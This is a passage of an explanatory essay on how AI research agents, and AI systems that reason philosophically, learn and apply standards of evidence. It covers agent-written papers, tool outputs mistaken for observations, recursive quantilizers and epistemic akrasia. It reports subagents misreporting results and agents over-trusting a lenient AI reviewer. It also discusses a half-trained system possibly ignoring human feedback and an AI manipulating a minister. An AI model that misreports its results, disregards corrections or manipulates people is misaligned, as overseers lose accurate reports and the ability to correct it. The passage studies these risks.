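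The agents also stopped too soon. The one working on personality had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas and settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Throughout, AI reviewers told them that the drafts were not good enough and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. The AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. (Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised this or would have rejected anything.)

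Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to look successful. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught five cases in which its helpers had misreported results. They had a better record on honesty than the two systems in Luo's study, though the tasks were different.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit something and could not report that they had made no progress. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. Another run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same faults, although it did find a real dataset.

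### What agents have achieved with a fixed measure

Agents do much better when people supply the measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. Agents beat the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model quickly. Others beat a limited human baseline at finding ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms by proposing changes to programs and keeping those that score well. Zhang and Li mention teams of agents that designed nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, which later passed laboratory tests.

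A few papers by agents have also passed peer review. The AI Scientist v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main conference of a leading language-technology society, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, a form of selective reporting similar to p-hacking.

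In most of these cases, the agent searched for something that would pass a test that people had chosen. If an agent devised a test that scientists then adopted, that would be much stronger evidence that machines can contribute standards of their own. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does part of this, since it develops its evaluators alongside its agents, but it uses those evaluators in its own training loop.

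The alarm question comes closer, because the agent had to invent a test for other people to use. Besides reaching a negative conclusion, the agent's paper proposed an alarm based on the prediction model's confidence. The alarm beat two established methods on artificial data, but its AUC fell from 0.76 on that data to 0.60 on real data, where guessing would give 0.5. The reviewer also recognised the alarm as either the same as one published method or a fraction of another, depending on which of the paper's two descriptions was right. The agent had to some extent converged on existing methods, but it had read the literature, and the similarity gave nobody a reason to adopt the test. One failed attempt is little to generalise from, and other agents may have done better.

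### When a model's opinion counts as an observation

Research agents get much of their evidence by calling *tools*, programs that return a result. A tool might read a sensor, search a database, or just put a question to another language model. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that common agent software treats all three alike. When a guess passes through a tool, the software labels it a "tool result" and records it as an observation. They call this *semantic laundering* because the claim gains credibility without any added support.

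Suppose an agent screening a new compound gives it a 20% chance of damaging the liver. It can order a lab test that detects 90% of harmful compounds and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. A positive result is nine times as likely for a harmful compound as for a harmless one, so it would raise the probability of harm from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 69% (odds of 9 to 4).

Suppose instead that the agent calls a tool named "toxicity expert", which passes the agent's concern to a second language model. The second model replies "high risk". If it gives this reply to any message that expresses concern, the reply is equally likely for harmful and harmless compounds, and the probability of harm should stay at 20%. But if the software records the reply alongside the laboratory results and the agent gives it the same weight, the probability rises to 69%. A second call to the same tool raises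 it to 95%, even though neither call tested the compound.

Romanchuk and Bondar propose that software should label each tool as an *observer*, a *computation* or a *generator*. Observers report on the world, computations transform existing observations by fixed rules, and generators produce new claims. In their scheme, a generator's output never counts as an observation. They argue that without these labels, software will partly rely on an agent's claims to certify those same claims, and that a better second model would not solve the problem.

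The diagnosis seems right, but the last step goes too far. Even though a language model is a generator, if it had correctly classified 900 of the last 1,000 compounds, its answer would provide evidence about the next one, just as the pneumonia classifier's did at hospital A. It matters whether the model's answer depends on the facts and how much it merely repeats what the agent already believed, and a better model can improve on both. The labels would still be useful, because they would prompt someone to ask for the track record before trusting the answer.

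Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument and no experiments, but something similar happened in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. One of the AI reviewing tools was more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

### Drift from human norms and the case for better ones

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, consider what happens if epistemic agents become common. They define an epistemic agent as a system that can pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes what people and other machines come to know. A system can meet this definition whether or not it really has beliefs. Research agents are one example, and the team expects that they could change what counts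 as evidence and as scientific method.

Marchal and colleagues worry about *epistemic drift*. If agents that are poorly aligned with human norms of knowledge produce, select and review more and more of what we read, they could pull our shared practices away from those norms, and people could lose the skills they would need to notice. The researchers therefore want agents to meet standards of demonstrated competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. They also call for technical records of where information came from, and for "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own abilities.

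The agents in Kirgis's study met only some of these demands. They were honest about their limitations, which is one epistemic virtue, and they released code that let others check their results. But they were not competent at interpreting those results.

Calibrating agents to human research norms is a problem because those norms are not very good. NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by sending a set of papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that an attempt to replicate 18 published studies that relied on language models did not fully reproduce any whose code could be run. An agent that copied human norms faithfully would not drift from them, but it would also miss the better methods that Takagi says may exist.

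AI agents could improve scientific practice without changing its standards. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents may produce publishable claims faster than anyone can verify them, and suggests using agents to run experiments that could prove a claim wrong. Scientists already endorse such experiments but have little incentive to run them.

More ambitiously, machines might learn to weigh evidence better than we do. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) treats a model's belief in a scientific claim as a probability that people can check against outcomes. It suggests that a well-calibrated model trained on a broad range of research could help scientists find systematic weaknesses in studies, a task that now depends largely on intuition.

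Drift and improvement in a machine's standards look the same at first, since both depart from what people do now, but we can sometimes tell them apart. If a machine accepted fewer unsound studies and rejected fewer sound ones than human reviewers do, it would have the better rule, even if nobody understood it.

This comparison requires someone to repeat the studies and judge the results independently of the machine. If agents from the same family also run the replications and write the reviews, their agreement could be another case of laundering. Marchal and colleagues are right to worry about human review becoming obsolete. Even someone who hopes that machines will find better methods than ours has reason to share this worry, because without an independent check people could not recognise a better method when a machine found one.

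## Philosophy: teaching standards where no answer can be checked

Philosophers almost never have an independent way to check their answers. No experiment will show that a philosopher is wrong about what knowledge is, the way a replication can show that a scientist was wrong about a drug. Philosophers still have standards for arguments, and they can teach them to students. Some of their arguments are about when a belief is justified, so a machine that learned to do philosophy would also learn to question and revise standards of evidence.

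### Reflective equilibrium and the stopped clock

One traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. By this definition, a nurse knows it is three o'clock if it is three o'clock, she believes it is, and she has good grounds for believing it.

Suppose she reads the time from a ward clock that has always been right. The clock shows three and it is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people would say she doesn't know the time, because she was lucky to look when she did. Philosophers call this a *Gettier case*, after Edmund Gettier, who published two such examples in 1963.

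One way to repair the definition is to require that the belief not depend on a false assumption. The nurse assumed that the clock was running, so by the new definition she doesn't know the time. But a colleague in another hospital might read a working clock, unaware that every other clock in the building has stopped. She assumes nothing false about her clock, so by the new definition she knows the time. Some people accept this, while others feel that she was lucky too. A philosopher who shares that feeling can either add another condition or keep the simpler definition and decide that the feeling was a mistake.

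This mutual adjustment of principles and judgements about cases is called *reflective equilibrium*. Goodman described it for rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it. The process ends when neither the principles nor the judgements give a reason to change the other. A simple and plausible principle can outweigh a judgement about a case, but the method doesn't fix how much weight each should get. Two careful philosophers can therefore start from the same cases and finish with different definitions. They would agree about every clock in both hospitals, so no further fact about the clocks would settle their dispute.

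### Learning what is correct from imperfect teachers

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asks how a machine could learn correct behaviour when nothing its teachers provide defines "correct". His main example is language. A child learning English can draw on three things:

- *What people say and write.* This includes typos and slips of the tongue, which the child has to learn not to copy.
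- *What people accept or correct.* Fluent speakers recognise mistakes better than they avoid them, but they sometimes misjudge a sentence.
- *Rules.* The rules that people can state usually hold, but after a great deal of work, linguists still can't state a set that covers every case.

Each is good evidence about correct English, but none defines it. Nearly everybody learns the language anyway. People could even recognise a system that had surpassed its teachers, for example by its immaculate spelling and its clear, correct arguments.

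Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single ideal of correct use. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and what makes a story gripping is not an extension of grammar. On his view, a superhuman writer would be better than people at many separate tasks rather than closer to one ideal. There seems to be no single ideal for standards of evidence either. Criminal courts and physics laboratories require different kinds of proof, and a learner would have to know which standard applies where.

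### Feedback on answers, on reasoning and on feedback

Demski wants a learner that can use feedback on its answers, its reasoning and how it interprets feedback. He assumes any of this feedback may be wrong.

Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that an argument is bad, and a teacher says it is bad. If the learner treats the teacher's word as 4:1 evidence, the odds that the argument is bad rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability rises to 31%. The teacher could instead tell the learner to set its probability to 80%. Demski prefers the first method because the teacher then has to judge only how strong her evidence is, not what the learner should conclude from everything it knows.

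Later the learner might find that this teacher's verdicts just before lunch are no better than chance. It should then be able to undo the update and return to 10%. It should also be able to work out that people who say they "don't understand" an argument often mean they don't endorse it. Demski calls feedback of this kind *reinterpretable*.

Feedback on reasoning is useful because a teacher can often see that a method is bad without being able to fault the answer. A simple Bayesian learner handles such feedback poorly. Suppose it assigns a probability of 30% to each of two hypotheses that share a bad habit, such as believing whoever spoke last, and 40% to a third without it. The teacher rejects one of the first two. If the learner deletes that hypothesis and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, the other hypothesis with the bad habit rises from 30% to 43%, although a person would now trust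 it less. Solomonoff's prior has the same fault, because when someone rules out a program, other programs that begin in the same way gain weight.

So the learner needs a way to generalise from criticism. That method may itself be faulty, so people need to be able to correct it too, along with the method for learning from those corrections, and so on without end. People can't give feedback at infinitely many levels, so Demski proposes that the learner share lessons between them. A preference for simple explanations, for example, helps at almost every level. He also wants every level to be open to criticism. He explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) that adding a supervisor to the system is not enough, because nothing would then supervise the supervisor.

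### How recursive quantilizers work

To show that these demands are not hopeless, Demski sketched a system built from *quantilizers*, programs that look for good options without insisting on the best one. A quantilizer needs a value function that scores options, a "safe" distribution that rarely produces disasters, and a fraction p. It ranks the options in the safe distribution by their scores and picks one at random from the top fraction p.

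If 1 in 10,000 options in the safe distribution is disastrous and p is one tenth, the risk of picking a disastrous option is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the value function is badly wrong, because at worst it ranks every disastrous option in the top tenth.

The value function, the safe distribution and p could all be mistaken, so Demski has the system learn them as well. He defines a bundle that contains one of each, together with an answer to whatever question people have asked. A bundle is a little like a philosopher who has an answer and also has views about what makes an answer good, which answers deserve consideration and how choosy to be. The system works like this:

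1. It draws three bundles at random from the current collection.
2. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and p from the third.
3. It uses these to choose a new bundle.
4. It repeats the process with the new bundles until another round no longer changes what the collection looks like.

The result resembles a reflective equilibrium, because the standards in the collection select bundles with the same standards. But bad standards can also be stable, since a collection whose bundles all favored flattery would keep selecting bundles that favor it. People therefore have to steer the system by influencing its starting collection. When they reject a bundle, the system lowers the probability of every starting collection that tends to produce it.

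Demski graded the design against his own list of requirements:

| Requirement | Demski's verdict |
|---|---|
| Any piece of feedback may be wrong | Not addressed directly |
| People can give uncertain feedback | Missing, but easy to add |
| The system can reinterpret feedback | A big failing |
| No scoring function is perfect | Very significantly addressed |
| The system learns at all levels | Very significantly addressed |
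| Levels share lessons | Significantly addressed |
| People can criticise the reasoning | Significantly addressed |
| No part is exempt from criticism | Somewhat addressed |
| The system generalises from criticism of its reasoning | Significantly addressed |

He considered the lack of reinterpretation the most serious problem. Someone has to decide how each piece of feedback changes the probabilities, and that decision is permanent, so a system that learned to understand people better would still respond to new feedback in the old way. The other main problem is that harmful bundles in the starting collection could select harmless-looking successors with subtle flaws and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to criticise.

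In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski tried to repair both faults. The first round takes human feedback literally, and later rounds may interpret it more intelligently, so the final system depends on both what people said and a better understanding of what they meant. This works in theory, where all the feedback is available before the process starts. In practice, people would add feedback along the way, and Demski warns that a half-trained system might start ignoring feedback on matters where it was sure people were wrong.

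Repetition also undermines the safety guarantee. If each round carries a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, then after 1,000 rounds the guarantee no longer limits the total risk. Demski suggests requiring each round to carry less risk than the last, perhaps half as much. The total would then stay below 1 in 500 for any number of rounds, but only if the system estimated its own risks correctly. By the end of the post, he suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

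### Shah's objections and Demski's replies

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people could give useful feedback at high levels. He argued that when people think about how to reason in general, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. The participants whose criteria changed as they graded outputs had this difficulty only one level above individual outputs. Shah also thought the requirements were stronger than necessary, because "we're probably fine" if a system has a decent idea of what it means to be helpful.

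Demski replied that his system must be able to accept feedback at every level but does not need to receive it at every one. For example, warnings about manipulation could carry over from low levels to high ones. In the exchange below *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah asked why the system should be able to handle feedback that nobody would ever give. Demski compared this ability to Bayes' rule, which is worth having in a form that covers any proposition even though people need it for only a few. He wanted the system to reason as if it had received the feedback people would give with more working memory, insofar as they think more memory would make them better reasoners.

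They also disagreed about a common way of interpreting human choices, which assumes that people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Shah thought it succeeded because it allowed for mistakes. Demski pointed out that the assumption fails wherever most people make the same mistake. For example, 70 out of 100 people might hear that a test is 90% accurate and conclude that anyone who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill, forgetting that the illness may be rare. A learner that relied on this assumption would conclude that people regard 90% as the right answer, even though most of the 70 would withdraw it once somebody explained the mistake.

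Shah's best reply was that a system can learn a subtler standard than the one its developers used to train it. Language models seem to learn a lot about what people mean, even though their training starts with imitation. He would rather have a method whose failures people can notice and repair than one that works for a system of any ability. For example, a system could behave cautiously outside a list of approved situations, which its developers could extend over time. This seems more practical for tasks where failures are visible. Failures in philosophy often aren't visible, because a system with the wrong idea of a good argument might look much like one with the right idea.

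Demski has continued the project in his series *Pointing at Normativity*, which now has ten posts, but in 2021 he still did not know how its central step should work. If hypotheses can judge each other, the system's trust in a hypothesis may depend on its trust in that same hypothesis, and a single observation can set off a chain of further changes. He thought this might have to violate Bayes' rule. Jérémy adds that systems built to examine themselves may not all reach the same conclusions about norms.

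### Carlsmith on extending our concepts to new cases

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that AI systems need to learn human-like philosophy in particular. He treats philosophy as a way of extending concepts to cases unlike the ones we learned them from. Machine learning researchers call the corresponding problem *out-of-distribution generalisation*, where a system has to act in situations outside the range of examples it learned from.

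One of Carlsmith's examples is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will give different answers, and so may people who share the same values but extend them differently. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that there is often no objectively correct way to extend them. We may still care a great deal that someone extends our concepts the way we do, even though our way is complicated, depends on accidents of human psychology, and we don't understand it very well. This is why he writes "human-like" rather than "good" or "correct". If he is right, teaching a machine this kind of philosophy is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

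He divides the challenge into capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, because a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at predicting how they would extend a concept. The main difficulty is getting the system to reason this way when it could reason differently. The lack of feedback makes this harder. Developers can train a forecaster on questions that will be answered next month, but they can't do the same for philosophy. They can see which views philosophers come to agree on, but those views may be false.

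People also differ in how they extend concepts, so someone has to decide whose way the machine should learn. Carlsmith compares this to the question of whose values an AI system should serve, and leaves both questions open.

He limits his claim in several ways. Systems that follow instructions don't need perfect philosophy, because people can keep making the big decisions and an unsure system can often ask them. It takes no subtle analysis to see that a machine should not kill people or lie about its motives. Many borderline cases also matter little, such as whether a self-copying pattern on a computer screen is alive. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, usually without permanent harm.

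Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. A system trying to convince a minister of something might be able to predict how she will react to any sequence of true statements, and pick the sequence most likely to persuade her. A good teacher also chooses the order of her points with care, so the line between teaching and manipulation is not obvious. Carlsmith thinks that for even fairly modest safety, very capable systems must extend our concept of manipulation as we would want, including to cases we can't understand. Whether the system manipulated the minister depends partly on whether she changed her mind for good reasons, and judging that requires a standard of justification.

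### Does anyone know what good philosophy is?

Wei Dai, who has long written about the role of philosophy in AI safety, thinks Carlsmith understates the difficulty. He thinks many of the problems come from our lack of a good explicit account of what philosophy is or should be, which is the subject of *metaphilosophy*. He worries that AI systems will become better than people at most things while their philosophy lags behind or becomes distorted, and that by then it could be too late to stop. He also doesn't expect the systems, by default, to recognise that they are bad at philosophy and see why this matters.

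Demski's example of language suggests that people might be able to teach philosophy without an explicit account of what makes it good, since parents teach children to speak without an explicit account of grammar. But a child who speaks badly soon finds that nobody understands her, and adults mostly agree about which sentences are wrong. A student of philosophy gets much weaker correction, because her teachers disagree about many of the central questions. So without an explicit account, people may still be able to teach philosophy, but it is hard to tell whether the teaching worked.

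The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, he estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

He argues partly by analogy with people, who know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe did not come into existence five minutes ago with false traces of a past. He thinks they also know some difficult philosophical truths. Evolution selected people for having offspring, not for doing philosophy, so their philosophical ability must be a by-product of something more general. Developers who deliberately aimed at philosophical ability might do better than evolution did. This is a reasonable argument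 against the view that machines could never do philosophy, but it will be less convincing to someone who doubts that philosophers have found moral truths.

He considers two plans in particular. One is a ladder in which philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the approved conclusion, and the best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. Like Demski's language learner, this plan relies on the fact that people recognise good work more easily than they produce it. He concedes that the ladder may not lead to a single view, because an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well. He would look for agreement between different systems, but systems that learned from the same books may agree for that reason alone.

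In the other plan, proposed by Carl Shulman, developers would build many systems with different *epistemic constitutions*, or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. The developers would test the systems on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then give the philosophical questions to the systems that did best.

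Suppose a system that favours simple principles gets 912 of 1,000 test questions right, and one that favours intuitions about cases gets 905. A gap that small could easily be due to luck. Yet the first might answer that the nurse with the only working clock knows the time, and the second that she doesn't. The test could eliminate a system that scored 600, but it gives no good reason to prefer one of these two, just as observing emeralds before 2030 can't show whether they are green or grue. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about uncheckable ones, and that a system may need the right intuitions to start with. He suggests combining the views of several of the best systems, which would at least show people where those systems disagree.

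### Where standards of evidence belong

Carlsmith thinks all rational beings are more likely to converge on similar practices in mathematics and science than in ethics. He suggests that different alien species would also plausibly develop similar ways of arguing about whether a new technology is safe, even though such reasoning is hard to test, because some ways of arguing lead to better predictions than others. Ethics is his clearest example of a field that may lack a single right method, though he suspects the same is true of some other philosophical questions.

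By this division, standards of evidence are partly about the world and partly about ethics. How often a pneumonia classifier will be right is a question about the world, and any species that wanted to predict it would have reason to reach the same figure. If Rudner is right, how certain a doctor should be before she prescribes a drug is an ethical question.

The dispute between reliabilists and followers of Brandom about accurate but untested classifiers is harder to categorize, because the two sides may agree about every patient such a classifier will ever see. One side may be right about what justification is. Or, as Carlsmith suspects of other concepts, our concept of justification may never have been precise enough to cover such a case, so that people have to decide how to extend it. In that case, a machine could learn by itself to predict as well as we do, or better, but it could learn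 what we would count as justified only from us.

### When an agent judges its own conclusion unjustified

A machine that has learned a standard of justification can apply it to its own beliefs. It may then hold a belief that it judges to be unjustified, a condition that philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), the philosopher Eno Agolli argues that a machine in this condition need not always give up the belief.

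In his example, an agent examines some software and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually faulty, without pointing to any error. The warning is wrong in this case, but the agent can't tell. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion.

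Philosophers disagree about such cases. Some say the warning removes the agent's justification, so it should give up the conclusion. Others say the agent should instead give up its judgement about itself, because that judgement is the mistake. A third group thinks the conclusion and the doubt can both be reasonable, because the software's code supports the conclusion and the evaluator's record supports the doubt.

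A designer could reply that an agent which can't tell good warnings from bad ones should obey a critic who is usually right. Agolli agrees, but he thinks some agents might be able to tell them apart without knowing it. He cites a study in which a classifier that read a language model's internal states detected the model's errors with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model itself. A model can therefore contain information about its errors that its self-reports leave out.

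He then imagines 1,000 conclusions that have received a warning. The reasoning was sound in 100 cases and defective in 900. An internal signal, such as confidence, is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones, and the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. Its self-assessment can't read the signal but has a check of its own, which gives these results for the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps:

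| Self-assessment | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Rejects | 57 | 44 |

If keeping a sound conclusion scores 1 point and keeping a defective one scores −1, the agent earns 95 − 45 = 50 points. If the self-assessment could veto conclusions, the agent would keep only those in the top row and earn 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but most of those involve conclusions the agent would have dropped anyway. The veto changes the result only in the 101 cases where the agent and the self-assessment disagree, and in those the self-assessment is wrong more often than right.

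The self-assessment is still useful. Suppose the agent can have a conclusion checked before reporting it, and each check deducts 0.2 points and catches every defect. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them first scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 approved conclusions, checking loses more points than it saves. So the agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions, continues to doubt them and has them checked.

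The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the signal were present in 80 of the sound cases and 90 of the defective ones, an agent that followed it would lose 10 points and would do better to give up every conclusion that received a warning. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that any current system works as his example requires. The studies he cites measure whether an answer is correct, which can differ from whether the reasoning was sound. He proposes experiments that would separate the two by including true conclusions reached by bad reasoning and false ones reached by good reasoning.

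His more general point, which needs fewer assumptions, is that a conflict between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment doesn't alone show which is wrong. Suppose an agent concludes that someone paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although different payments in this ledger can have the same number. When the agent assesses itself, it rightly rejects the conclusion, but it keeps it anyway. From the outside, this conflict looks the same as the one about the software, but here the agent should drop the conclusion.

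Training an agent to agree with itself is therefore risky, because it can learn to abandon good conclusions or approve of bad ones. Something similar to the first problem occurred in another study that Agolli cites, where language models reviewed their own answers without outside help and changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Philosophers face the same problem when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case. Reflective equilibrium is a method for removing the conflict, but it doesn't specify which side to revise. Agolli's rule is that a self-assessment should always prompt a closer look, but should be allowed to overturn conclusions only if there is evidence that allowing it to do so makes the agent better at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning. People can gather that evidence for software by trying to exploit the code, but for a definition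 of knowledge they would first have to agree on which arguments were sound, and they would have only reflective equilibrium to settle that.
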